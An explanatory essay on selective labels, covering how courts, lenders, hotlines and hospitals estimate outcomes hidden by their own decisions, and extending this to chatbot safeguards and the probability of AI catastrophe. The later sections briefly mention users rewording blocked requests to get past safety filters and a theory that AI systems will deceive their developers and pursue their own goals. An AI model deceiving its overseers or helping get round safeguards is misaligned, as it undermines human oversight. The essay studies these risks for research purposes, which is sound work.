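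Even a perfect prediction of Y⁰ would omit part of what a decision-maker needs to know. Imai and colleagues point out that two defendants can be equally likely to reoffend if released, although cash bail would prevent the offence for only one of them. Bail might even cause some defendants to commit an offence they otherwise would not have. Imai and colleagues' "triage scores" therefore account for the outcome under each possible decision.

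### Taking an estimate to a new place

An agency may also want to know how well a tool will work in a place that has no labels. Suppose a neighbouring county has 200 low-risk and 800 high-risk calls per 1,000. The analyst can multiply each call's weight by its risk group's share of calls in the new county divided by that group's share in the old one, which is 0.2/0.6 for low-risk calls and 0.8/0.4 for high-risk calls. The baseline rate for the new county is then (60/3 + 200 × 2)/1,000, or 42%.

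*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) builds a doubly robust estimator that applies both corrections to a model's prediction errors. The second correction also requires that cases with the same recorded characteristics carry the same risk in both places. If the new place has no labels, its data cannot show whether this is true.

They tried the method on intensive care records, training a model at one US hospital and estimating its error at three others with different mixes of patients. When they simulated the outcomes, and so knew the true error, the new estimator had the least bias at all three. The 2020 estimator, which corrects only for missing labels, was biased at these hospitals but roughly right at one where the mix of patients did not change.

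The methods sometimes gave different estimates when applied to real outcomes, which existed only if a doctor had ordered the relevant laboratory test. For a blood marker of heart trouble, the older estimator estimated significantly lower error at two of the hospitals. Ulichney and Coston could not check which estimate was right, because the untested patients had no results.

Further simulations broke the conditions one at a time. An unrecorded factor made every estimator increasingly biased, as did a change in risk among patients with the same characteristics. The new estimator stayed unbiased when labels became scarce in one region of the data. But where labels run out, it can rely only on the outcome model's extrapolation, and real patients may not follow the simulated pattern.

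### Fairness measured on the baseline outcome

The same weights can correct a tool's error rates. Suppose a tool flags all 400 high-risk calls in the hotline example and none of the low-risk ones. Among calls left alone, 536 ended well, including 50 the tool flagged, so its false positive rate appears to be 9%. After weighting, 740 calls would have ended well without intervention, including 200 flagged ones, so the rate rises to 27%. The false negative rate falls from 52% (54/104) to 23% (60/260).

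Mishler and colleagues use these corrected rates in a fairness standard called counterfactual equalized odds. A tool meets it if, for groups a and b:

P(flagged | Y⁰ = y, group a) = P(flagged | Y⁰ = y, group b), for both y = 0 and y = 1

This version of equalized odds requires both groups to have the same false positive and false negative rates on baseline outcomes. The ordinary version uses the recorded outcome Y instead, and a tool can meet one version while violating the other.

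In the tutoring example, a perfect model flagged 40 boys, and tutors kept 20 of them from failing, so the model seemed unfair to boys when judged on recorded results. Suppose those 20 boys were all in the same class, and the school removes the apparent unfairness by retraining the model not to flag pupils from that class. The model now flags exactly the pupils who failed, so its recorded error rates are zero for both sexes. But it misses 20 of the 40 boys who need a tutor and none of the girls who do, so its false negative rate on baseline outcomes is 50% for boys and zero for girls. If the school uses this model to assign tutors next year, boys from that class will get no help.

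Mishler and colleagues simulated a less extreme version. In the minority group, 40% of students would fail without a tutor, and 60% of those students already had one. In the majority group, the figures were 20% and 40%. Their hypothetical tool had the same error rates on recorded results in both groups, with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%. If tutoring always works, these settings imply that the tool flags 38% of the minority students who need a tutor, compared with 52% in the majority. If a school tutored all the flagged students and no others, the share of minority students in need who get a tutor would fall from 60% to 38%.

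Coston and colleagues proved that equal error rates on recorded outcomes carry over to baseline outcomes only if a certain balance holds between the groups. They consider this balance unlikely where decision-makers treat equally risky people differently, or where intervention helps one group more. In their artificial data, the original model had equal baseline error rates for both groups. A standard fairness correction made the recorded rates equal but the baseline false negative rates unequal, at 58% and 64%, measured by averaging risk scores instead of counting flags. The group with the higher rate had been less likely to get help.

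Mishler and colleagues adjust an existing tool to meet the counterfactual standard by randomly changing some of its flags. They choose the probabilities of a change for each group to minimise mistakes while keeping the gaps between groups in doubly robust estimates of error rates below a set limit. They tried this on COMPAS scores for 5,278 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with a limit of five percentage points.

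| Baseline error rate | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, Black defendants | 43% | 39% |
| False positives, white defendants | 24% | 42% |
| False negatives, Black defendants | 30% | 36% |
| False negatives, white defendants | 53% | 41% |

The adjustment raised the overall error rate only from 36% to 39%. But much of the new equality came from flagging more white defendants who would not have reoffended, while the false positive rate for Black defendants fell by just four points. A court might reasonably reject that trade-off. The estimates are also shaky, because judges surely knew more about defendants than the data recorded, which was little more than sex, age, prior crimes and the seriousness of the charge. Mishler and colleagues present the results only as an illustration.

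Checking one characteristic at a time can also hide a problem in a small group, such as older women of one ethnicity. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, therefore compare baseline error rates across every combination of characteristics. They found that the doubly robust formula can produce false positive rates below 0 or above 1, so their main estimates use weighting alone. Those estimates always fall between 0 and 1, but they are not protected against a bad model of the decisions, as doubly robust estimates are.

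### When decisions shape the next round of data

A lender's decisions affect future applicants as well as which outcomes are recorded. Someone who repays a loan gets a better credit score, but an applicant the lender refuses doesn't get that chance. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies whether a lender can stay fair over many rounds when it sees repayment only from the people it accepts.

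They prove that results can be equal among accepted applicants without being equal overall. One common standard, equality of opportunity, requires that people who would repay be equally likely to get a loan in each group. Every accepted applicant got a loan, so among them this likelihood is always 100% and the measured gap between groups is zero, however unfairly the lender treats other applicants.

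Filling in the missing labels with a model's predictions creates another problem. If the lender wants to compare the share of each group that would repay, the gap it measures is:

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

Here r is the share of a group that the lender refuses, and ε is the average error in the predictions for those people. If the lender refuses half of group 1 and overestimates the repayment rate of those refused by 10 percentage points, while making no error for group 0, the measured gap is five points too high. A true gap of minus five points would then be measured as zero. An algorithm trained to shrink the measured gap could therefore succeed by making prediction errors that offset the true gap.

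Valdrighi and colleagues designed an algorithm that avoids this by keeping the accepted and refused groups similar enough that the labels it collects remain informative about the people it refuses. In a simulated lending market, its average gap in opportunity was 0.03, compared with 0.05 for a method with access to everyone's true repayment outcome. Four methods that could measure fairness only among accepted applicants, or ignored it, had gaps between 0.30 and 0.41. But the lender made much less money with the new algorithm, which turned 1,000 units into about 1,246, compared with about 1,625 under the less fair methods.

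The algorithm maintains overlap by sometimes accepting risky applicants, some of whom default. A lender can tolerate those losses to gain information, but Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that learning by trying out decisions may not be feasible when the consequences are severe.

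## Bounding the answer when the records are incomplete

Reweighting put the hotline's baseline rate at 26%, but the county's files would look the same if staff had acted on the fear in callers' voices and the true rate were 32%. No test on the files can rule out such unrecorded factors, so an analyst must either assume they don't matter or work out every answer consistent with the files.

### Worst-case bounds

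Staff left 640 of the 1,000 calls alone, and 104 of those ended badly. They investigated the other 360, whose baseline outcomes are unknown. If none of the 360 would have ended badly without an investigation, the baseline rate is 104/1,000, or 10.4%. If all of them would have, it is 464/1,000, or 46.4%. In symbols:

P(Y = 1, T = 0) ≤ P(Y⁰ = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1, T = 0) + P(T = 1)

The range is 36 percentage points wide because staff investigated 36% of calls, and the outcomes of those calls are unseen. More calls would make the estimate of each end more precise, but would not narrow the range if staff kept investigating the same share. If staff investigated every call, the range would run from 0% to 100%.

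The records are least informative about high-risk calls. Staff investigated 300 of the 400, so the bounds are 12.5% and 87.5%. The bounds for low-risk calls are much closer together, at 9% and 19%, because staff investigated only 60 of the 600.

Charles Manski (2003) argues in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* that inference always requires assumptions about the population and the sampling, in addition to data. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions, but fewer people have reason to believe them. Manski calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*. The hotline's 26% is a single number, but it depends on the assumption that staff used no information from outside the file. The range from 10.4% to 46.4% doesn't need that assumption, but it is too wide to settle most questions.

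Comparing several decision-makers with similar cases can narrow the range. In the earlier lending example, the lenient lender's records bound the overall default rate between 9% and 19%, and the strict lender's bound it between 3.6% and 43.6%. The true rate must lie in both ranges, so it is between 9% and 19%. The earlier estimates of 11.3% and 18% both fall within these bounds.

### Judges with and without advice

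Sometimes an institution only needs to know which of two ways of deciding is better, and it can compare them exactly even when it knows neither error rate. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* for human decisions made with and without an algorithm's advice.

The records show false negatives, the cases left alone that ended badly, but not false positives, the cases where someone stepped in needlessly. If two decision-makers handle comparable groups of cases of the same size, both groups contain the same number of cases that would end well if left alone. Each of these is either correctly left alone, which the records show, or a false positive. So a decision-maker who correctly leaves 10 more cases alone than the other must make 10 fewer false positives.

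For example, out of 1,000 similar applicants each, the lenient lender made 810 good loans and 90 that defaulted, and the strict lender made 564 and 36. Nobody knows how many good applicants either lender refused, but the lenient lender refused 246 fewer and had 54 more defaults. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the lenient lender did better by 192 mistakes per 1,000 applicants.

Let ℓ be the cost of a false positive relative to a false negative. The strict lender does better only if ℓ is below 54/246, or about 0.22. D'Amour points out that the costs may fall on different people, since a default hurts the lender and a wrongful refusal hurts the applicant. D'Amour also links the result to the two quantities used in contraction, the failure rate and the share of cases left alone:

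change in cost = (1 + ℓ) × change in failure rate − ℓ × change in share left alone

For the lenders at ℓ = 1, this is 2 × 5.4 − 30, or −19.2 percentage points, the same 192 mistakes per 1,000.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release a defendant on a signature or require cash bail. Here T=1 means cash bail, and Y⁰ is what the defendant would do if released on a signature. Some defendants pay the bail and go free, so T=1 is not the same as jail. For a random half of cases, the judge received a recommendation and the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score calculated from age and nine facts about criminal history. Defendants were not supposed to know whether the judge had seen the score, because the comparison is valid only if the advice affects their behaviour solely through the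 judge's decision.

The analysis covered 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial. Advice made no statistically significant difference to the judge's error rate for failure to appear, new crime or new violent crime, and the estimates were fairly precise.

One reason may be that the advice changed few decisions. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in about 75% when the judge had. The researchers also searched for the best rule for when to show the recommendation, using new crime as the outcome. The rule they found showed it only for defendants with high scores on all three risks, and lowered the error rate by about one percentage point.

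### An algorithm deciding alone

No court in the trial let an algorithm decide by itself, but an analyst can calculate what the algorithm would have recommended in every case. Let A=0 mean that it would have recommended release without bail. Where the algorithm and the judge agree, replacing one with the other changes nothing. Where the judge released someone for whom the algorithm would have required bail, the records show what happened after the release. But where the judge required bail and the algorithm would not have, the records don't show what would have happened if the person had been released without it.

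Each of those cases could count for or against the algorithm. If the defendant would have offended, the algorithm adds a false negative, at a cost of 1. If not, it avoids a false positive, saving ℓ. The two possibilities are 1 + ℓ apart, so with one group of human decisions and no use of recorded characteristics, the bounds on the difference in cost have a width of:

(1 + ℓ) · P(T = 1, A = 0)

Suppose that in 10% of cases judges step in and the algorithm would not. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the width of the bounds is 2 × 10%, or 20 percentage points. In the Dane County trial, the share of such cases was 9.4% without advice and 7.4% with it, which gives widths of 18.8 and 14.8 points.

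A range that wide can still settle the question if all of it lies on one side of zero. Among 1,000 cases decided without advice, the risk score would have required bail for about 207 people whom the judge released on a signature. If 30 of them offended, the score would have corrected 30 of the judge's mistakes and added 177, a net increase of 147. The judge also required bail for 94 people whom the score would have released. Even if the judge was wrong about all 94, the score would have made 53 more mistakes than the judge in total. If the judge was right about all of them, it would have made 241 more.

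In the trial, the score alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, with no significant difference in false negatives overall. For violent crime, the data favoured the judge whenever a false positive was at least 0.35 times as bad as a false negative. For failure to appear, the threshold was 1.63, so someone who regards a missed court date as worse than unnecessary bail could not choose between the judge and the score on this evidence. The researchers tried values of this ratio, ℓ, from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data favoured the score.

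They also gave Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in 2024, the same facts about each defendant and asked it for a decision. It too was harsher than the judge and made more mistakes overall, mainly because it produced more false positives. This test used one prompt and an old model, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. An analyst could use the same trial data to bound the performance of those models, and would need only each model's decision in every case.

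Using both halves of a trial makes the bounds narrower. Suppose a lending algorithm would approve 700 of 1,000 applicants. Under a careful human policy, 520 of the 700 get loans and repay, and 20 default. Under a looser policy tried on similar applicants, 500 repay and 80 default. The careful policy leaves 160 outcomes unseen and the looser one leaves 120. But the careful policy shows that at least 520 of the 700 would repay, and the looser one shows that at least 80 would default, so only 100 remain in doubt. D'Amour explains that this improves on contraction, which uses only the most lenient decision-maker.

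The Dane County study tested something different from the New York simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, which may explain why its findings seem to contradict the large gains they reported. The New York algorithm learned from hundreds of thousands of cases, whereas the Dane County score uses a short, fixed formula. The simulation also held the release rate constant, so the algorithm could improve on the judges only by choosing different people to release. In Dane County, the score would have required bail in 36.5% of the cases decided without advice, compared with the judge's 25.2%, and a harsher rule usually produces more false positives. The simulation filled in outcomes for people whom judges had jailed, and the Dane County analysis did not. A better algorithm with a higher threshold might outperform the Dane County judge, but the risk score now in use there probably would not.

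### Limiting how much unrecorded factors can matter

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) lets the analyst limit the effect of unrecorded factors, rather than assume they have no effect or allow them any effect. One version limits how many times riskier, or less risky, the unseen cases can be than seen cases with the same recorded characteristics.

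In the hotline example, 10% of the low-risk calls and 50% of the high-risk calls that staff left alone ended badly. Suppose the calls they investigated were at most 1.5 times as risky as those left alone in the same risk group. Without investigation, at most 9 of the 60 investigated low-risk calls and 225 of the 300 investigated high-risk calls would have ended badly. Adding the 104 recorded bad outcomes gives 338 of 1,000 calls, an upper bound of 33.8%.

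| Risk of unseen calls, relative to similar seen calls | Baseline rate |
|---|---|
| The same | 26% |
| Between 2/3 and 1.5 times | 20.8% to 33.8% |
| Between half and twice | 18.2% to 41.6% |
| No limit | 10.4% to 46.4% |

The true rate of 32% in the frightened-caller scenario falls within the range in the second row, because the investigated high-risk calls were 1.4 times as risky as the others.

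A proxy can put limits on an outcome that was never observed. Suppose 5% of refused loan applicants default on a credit card, and 90% of accepted applicants either repay both the card and the loan or default on both. If that 90% also holds for refused applicants, between 5% and 15% of them would have defaulted on the loan. The upper figure assumes that everyone who defaulted on the card would also have defaulted on the loan, along with another 10% of refused applicants who repaid the card. The range depends on the 90% figure, which nobody can check for refused applicants because they never got the loan.

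Rambachan and colleagues used the first kind of limit on 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Only about a third led to a loan. In the other cases, the bank refused or the applicant turned down the offer. The researchers measured a credit score's mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened. Assuming no unrecorded factors, the error was 0.143. If applicants without loans could be up to twice as likely to default as similar borrowers, it was between 0.138 and 0.182.

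The method is most useful for showing how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Assuming no unrecorded factors, the score's error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the rest. The bounds for the two groups overlapped only once the assumptions allowed applicants without loans to be 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. Someone who thinks that implausible can conclude that the score is less accurate for poorer applicants. But the result depends on the measure. The score's ranking of applicants, measured by AUROC, was almost equally accurate for both groups even before allowing for unrecorded factors.

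The bank analysis also assumed that applicants without loans were at least as risky as similar borrowers. That makes sense for people the bank refused, but it is less convincing for people who turned the bank down, since some may have had a better offer from a competitor that considered them safe.

The same difficulty is much greater in medicine, where doctors test the patients who worry them and the unseen outcomes often belong to healthier people. Schubert and colleagues built a simulation to explain why their heart models ranked untested patients worse than chance. Only some of the simulated disease showed on the electrocardiogram, and doctors also responded to a clinical sign that was missing from the model's data. The settings imply that among patients with the least suspicious electrocardiograms, about 75% of those tested had the disease, compared with 14% of those not tested. Among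 patients with the most suspicious electrocardiograms, 56% of both groups had it. A model that learned the tested patients' risks perfectly would therefore rank the untested patients backwards, because risk fell among tested patients as the electrocardiograms became more suspicious but rose among untested patients.

In the simulation, reweighting by the recorded inputs left the AUROC unchanged at 0.378. Weights that used the hidden sign raised it to 0.638, but a hospital can't calculate those weights if nobody records the sign. A limit of "between half and twice" the risk of similar tested patients would not have contained the truth either, because untested patients with the least suspicious traces had less than a fifth of that risk.

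Training only on disease that shows on the trace also gave 0.638, which suggests that a practical remedy is to choose an outcome that the model's inputs can reveal. The hospital data support this. When the model had learned to detect fully blocked arteries, the share of untested patients who had a serious cardiac event within 30 days rose from 2.7% in the lowest tenth of scores to 30.5% in the highest. When it had learned to detect unstable angina, which can leave the trace normal, the share fell from 34.3% to 5.7%.

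### Conclusions that hold for every possible outcome

An institution may be able to improve a tool without narrowing the bounds. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* examines whether an existing algorithm lies on the fairness-accuracy frontier. An algorithm is on the frontier if no alternative improves fairness or either group's accuracy without worsening another of these three measures. In the version without assumptions about the missing outcomes, accuracy is the share of correct decisions, and fairness is measured by the gap between the rates at which the two groups are flagged. The gap can be calculated without outcomes, so only accuracy is uncertain.

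The method fills in every missing outcome in the existing algorithm's favour. Suppose the algorithm flags all 30 defendants of a certain kind. Judges released 20 of them, and 18 did not offend. If the other 10 would all have offended, flagging everyone is wrong 18 times and flagging no one is wrong 12 times. Any other assumption about the 10 makes flagging everyone look worse, so an alternative that makes fewer errors under the assumption most favourable to the algorithm makes fewer errors under all of them.

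If the existing algorithm fails this test, the method constructs a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This could matter in court, because US employment law can forbid a selection procedure when a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests. Passing the test proves much less, since the algorithm might be on the frontier only under the assumption most favorable to it. The method also requires some recorded good and bad outcomes for every kind of case. The October 2026 draft does not apply the method to real data.

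Averages are easier to bound than rare, large losses. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives bounds on tail risk, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. Suppose a lender that has refused 10% of applicants wants to know the average loss in the worst 5% of cases if it approved everyone. It can lose at most $10,000 on a loan. The refused applicants could make up the entire worst 5%, so without further assumptions the upper bound is $10,000, however well the recorded loans performed. To lower it, the lender would have to learn the outcomes of more than half of the people it refused, or assume a limit on how different they are from its borrowers. *Hidden Tails* also ranks missing outcomes by how much learning each one would reduce the uncertainty, relative to its cost, which would help the lender decide whom to approve as a test.

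## Which conditions an unprecedented catastrophe breaks

A lender can approve a few applicants it would normally refuse to see whether they repay, and a court can look at the records of a more lenient judge. These options exist because someone has approved or released similar people, or could safely do so. The table lists the conditions that the methods for courts and lenders depend on, and compares a bail decision with a chatbot request that a safeguard blocked and with an AI catastrophe.

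| Condition | Bail decision | Blocked chatbot request | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Holds for most defendants, but not where every judge detains | Fails above a fixed cut-off, holds where the cut-off varies | Fails for every system able to cause one |
| Many comparable cases | Hundreds of thousands | Possibly millions | None |
| No effect of one case on another | Mostly holds | Doubtful, because blocked users try again | Fails, because one catastrophe would change or end the other cases |
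| Agreed outcome | Clear for a missed court date | Clearer for dangerous text than for later harm | Disputed |
| Stable process | Roughly, over a few years | Changes with each new model and each new trick | Changes with each generation of systems |
| Letting some cases through to learn | Acceptable for borderline cases at most | Acceptable for mild requests | Unacceptable |

Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used several classes of events that may resemble an AI catastrophe to collect benchmarks for the likelihood of human extinction, or of AI capturing humanity's resources. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, doubt that such comparisons help. They accept that no comparison is perfect. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, and that is good enough for insurance.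 But they argue that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The outcome is also hard to define. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The project's definition of existential catastrophe included human extinction and any collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. Nobody could confirm such a collapse until the million years had passed, whereas a clerk can record a missed court date the same day.

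The size of the disagreement depended on the definition. The worried group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveys competing definitions, which differ, for example, on whether the loss is of potential or of expected value.

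### Blocked requests are selective labels

Suppose a company runs software that scores each chatbot request for danger and refuses those above a cut-off. Its records have selective labels. If the chatbot answers (T=0), the company can look for signs that the user misused the answer. If the software blocks the request (T=1), the company never learns whether the user would have misused an answer. A banned user is even more like a jailed defendant, because the ban prevents the behaviour that would have shown whether it was necessary.

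The methods for courts and lenders can therefore apply. Suppose the safeguard blocks 40 of 1,000 requests about toxic chemicals, and the company later traces misuse to 3 of the 960 it answered. Without assumptions about the blocked requests, the baseline rate of misuse is between 0.3% and 4.3%. If the company also assigns some users at random to a looser version, which blocks 20 requests per 1,000, and traces misuse to 5 of the 980 answered, the range narrows to between 0.5% and 2.5%. The looser version raises the lower bound, as Chen and colleagues' proof implies: the most lenient of several decision-makers gives the tightest lower bound. The company could also use contraction to compare a new safeguard with the stricter version.

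Unlike a court, the company can run a blocked request privately and read what the chatbot would have written. If the outcome of interest is dangerous text, this recovers the missing label. But it doesn't show what the user would have done with the text. The company often can't see that for answered requests either, so it probably undercounts misuse. Blocked users may also reword the request or try another company's chatbot, so the outcome of one request can depend on how safeguards treated other requests.

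### Letting some cases through to learn

A fixed cut-off blocks every case above it, so overlap fails there. More data from the same rule may not help. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a simulated bank. The bank first lends only to people above a certain credit score, then trains a model on their repayments and uses it to choose borrowers. When the initial cut-off was 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the model's decisions were essentially useless, however much data the bank collected.

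Retraining may never correct the mistake. Many learning algorithms change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data. If a strict lender's rule makes no errors among the people it accepts, such an algorithm leaves the rule unchanged, and the lender never discovers that some people it refuses would have repaid.

Kilbertus and colleagues' remedy is an exploring policy, which secures overlap by giving every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. The chance can be small, and a fixed schedule, such as accepting every hundredth applicant, can replace randomness. The lender can then reweight the outcomes. If it randomises, it knows the chance of acceptance exactly, and no unrecorded factor can have influenced the random choice. Analysts of court records usually have to assume that no such factor influenced the decisions.

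*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) counts the losses a lender suffers while learning, which Kilbertus and colleagues do not. It uses a simpler model in which all applicants look alike. Suppose a lender gains 0.2 units from a repaid loan and loses 0.8 from a default, so it breaks even at 80% repayment. It thinks a new group of applicants is equally likely to have a repayment rate of 90% or 60%. The average of these is 75%, so the expected loss is 0.05 units on a single loan and 2.5 on a trial of 50. But the lender will almost certainly learn from the trial which rate is right. If it is 90%, the next 1,000 loans will earn about 100 units. There is an even chance of this, so the expected gain from later loans is about 50 units, far more than the trial's expected loss.

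Wei proves that the lender's best policy is to start out lenient, approving some loans it expects to lose money on, and become stricter as evidence accumulates. If results are bad enough, the lender stops for good and sees no more outcomes, so an unlucky start can lead it to permanently refuse a group that would have repaid. When the lender cares only about its average result over an unlimited future, the best policy never stops lending completely, because any finite cost of learning becomes negligible.

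These results assume that the decision-maker can bear the loss from a failure and use the lesson later. A default costs the lender no more than the loan and its interest. A court's failures harm other people, and Kilbertus and colleagues give releasing defendants by coin flip as an example of unethical exploration. A chatbot company might reasonably answer a random 1% of mildly suspicious requests, but not a random 1% of requests for help making a nerve agent.

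Estimating a 1% risk of catastrophe by trial takes hundreds of trials and probably several catastrophes. If one of them is irreversible, there may be no later decisions for the estimate to improve. A company can explore more cautiously by releasing a system to a few users first. That can reveal harms that grow with the number of users, but it is not a safe way to test for harm that a single copy could cause.

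### When people react to the rule

Exploration is also harder to interpret if people change their behaviour in response to the rule. Applicants may alter their finances to suit a lender's model, and chatbot users may learn which words trigger a refusal. The next round of data then comes from a population that the current model has changed. Researchers call this performative prediction. If the changes are gradual enough and every outcome is visible, repeated retraining settles on a model that best fits the population it produces.

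That result can fail when labels are selective. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on accepted cases can take a model as far from the stable one as the permitted settings allow. Missing labels alone can cause this, even if nobody reacts to the model.

Valdrighi and colleagues instead use the real outcome for each accepted applicant and a pessimistic one for each refused applicant. With no other information, a refused applicant's chance of repaying could be anywhere from 0 to 1. They narrow this range by limiting how quickly the chance can change between similar applicants. For example, suppose 90% of borrowers with a score of 650 repay, and the rate can change by at most 10 percentage points for every 50 points of score. Applicants with a score of 550 must then have a repayment rate of at least 70%.

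In a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, this assumption eventually narrowed the average range for refused applicants to about 16%–24%. The resulting model was closer than any competing method's to a model trained on everyone's labels. A doubly robust estimator performed badly, possibly because a fixed cut-off gives some applicants no chance of acceptance.

The weak point is the limit on how quickly repayment can change. The main experiment assumed that the lender knew this limit, but a lender with a fixed cut-off can't learn it from accepted applicants alone. In a further test, the researchers estimated the limit from a small group of applicants accepted at random, so the method still benefited from some exploration.

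A similar limit could be applied to AI systems. If risk rises only gradually with capability, a system slightly more capable than those already in use should be only slightly more dangerous. But evidence from released systems can't establish how quickly risk rises at higher levels of capability, and the limit would no longer hold if a new ability appeared suddenly.

### Bounds from zero to one

For an AI catastrophe, the relevant cases are releases of systems able to cause one. As far as anyone knows, nobody has released such a system, so the chance of seeing an outcome is zero for every relevant kind of case.

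Reweighting then requires division by zero, and an outcome model can only extrapolate from weaker systems. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* obtains exact answers only under strict overlap, which means that the chance of seeing an outcome stays above some fixed positive level for every kind of case. The worst-case bounds add the share of recorded catastrophes, which is 0, to the share of unseen cases, which is 1:

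0 ≤ P(Y⁰ = 1) ≤ 0 + 1

Comparing decision-makers doesn't help either, unless one of them is willing to release a system that the others withhold. A lenient lender gives other lenders useful information and bears most of the losses from its own bad loans, whereas a reckless AI company could cause a catastrophe that harms its competitors and everyone else.

A range from 0 to 1 is no reason to treat the risk as 50% or as zero. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that acting only on existing evidence will systematically neglect harms without precedent. One of their examples is California governor Gavin Newsom, who called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed an AI safety bill. They argue that a lack of evidence is a reason to pass rules that make companies document and disclose more. Such rules could add information without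 anyone having to risk the harm.

### Whether evidence can settle the probability

The bounds use only recorded outcomes, but scientists often estimate probabilities from other evidence. The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that this won't work for an AI catastrophe either. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks agree on it given the available evidence. The chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical, but the essay argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not.

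The argument starts from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two theories, A and B:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If both theories predicted the evidence equally well, it is 1 and the odds stay the same. The essay claims that theories that predict disaster and theories that predict safety fit the history of AI so far equally well, so that history doesn't change the odds between them. The essay calls this evidential screening.

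Suppose one group of theories puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% and another puts it at 1%. Someone who gives the high-risk theories 90% of the weight gets an overall chance of 72%, while someone who gives them 10% gets 9%. If every new observation is equally likely under both groups of theories (a likelihood ratio of 1), these two people can study the same evidence for years without changing their estimates.

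Favouring simpler theories may not give an ideal reasoner objective starting weights, because a theory's simplicity depends on the language used to state it. The essay contrasts the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has compared building advanced AI to risky surgery for a fatal condition, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who mocked the comparison in a parable about people welcoming an asteroid. A theory that is short in one framework may be long in the other. In the usual mathematical treatment, each extra bit of length halves a theory's starting weight, so a difference of 10 bits changes it by a factor of about 1,000. The length of a translation between the two languages limits the disagreement, but the limit may be too loose to help.

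New evidence can even widen the disagreement between the two sides. Suppose an AI model discovers many unknown security flaws in software. One side may raise its estimate of the risk because it concludes that AI is advancing faster than people can control it. The other may lower its estimate because it expects the warning to prompt governments to act.

The essay treats this as a random walk, in which each observation moves the two sides one step closer together or one step further apart. If 60% of observations bring them closer, a gap of 10 steps closes after about 50 observations on average. If most observations push them apart, the gap may never close. Whether it closes, and how quickly, depends on this percentage, which the essay does not measure for real evidence about AI.

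If a catastrophe means the permanent loss of humanity's potential, nobody can confirm one by watching any finite stretch of history, because a recovery might come later. The essay proves that any computer program that classifies possible futures in finite time must get some of them wrong. This is a good reason to avoid "permanent" in a definition meant for measurement. A definition such as "AI kills at least a billion people before 2100" avoids the problem, but people could still disagree about how likely that event is.

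### The asteroid objection

A commenter on the essay asked readers to imagine a planet that no meteor has ever hit. Its inhabitants' telescopes show a Moon-sized object heading straight for them. They still know enough physics and geology to estimate what the impact would do. A lack of precedent therefore doesn't by itself make a probability unknowable.

The author agreed and replied that the inhabitants face a new event with a familiar mechanism. Observations of gravity and other moving objects test the same physics that will govern the impact, so people who start with different views will converge. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how scientists estimate this kind of risk for Earth. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how frequency falls as size increases. They extend that relationship to impacts larger than any they have observed, and separately estimate how large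 an impact would cause a global catastrophe.

With AI, the author argued, people disagree about the mechanism itself. On one theory, AI systems will deceive their developers and pursue goals of their own; on another, institutions will keep such systems under control. If the two sides agree about how a catastrophe would come about, they can use ordinary observations to measure the parts of that process, even though nobody has seen the end result. Otherwise, they may also disagree about what the observations mean.

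The commenter also argued that the world already contains plenty of relevant evidence, because people arguing about AI catastrophe appeal to claims about algorithms, economics and politics, many of which can be tested. An ideal reasoner with unlimited patience could work through those claims, or even simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence. The author replied that no amount of evidence helps if both theories predict all of it. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help either, since a reasoner who doesn't know which rules govern the world would have to simulate every set of rules that fits history so far.

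This answer is correct for theories that make identical predictions, but the essay assumes that the main theories about AI are like this. Its claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the starting odds unchanged is too strong. If a theory implies a constant 1% risk of catastrophe each year, the chance of a thousand safe years is about 1 in 23,000, so such a record would be strong evidence against that theory. The argument works best over short periods and for theories in which the danger comes entirely from systems that nobody has built.

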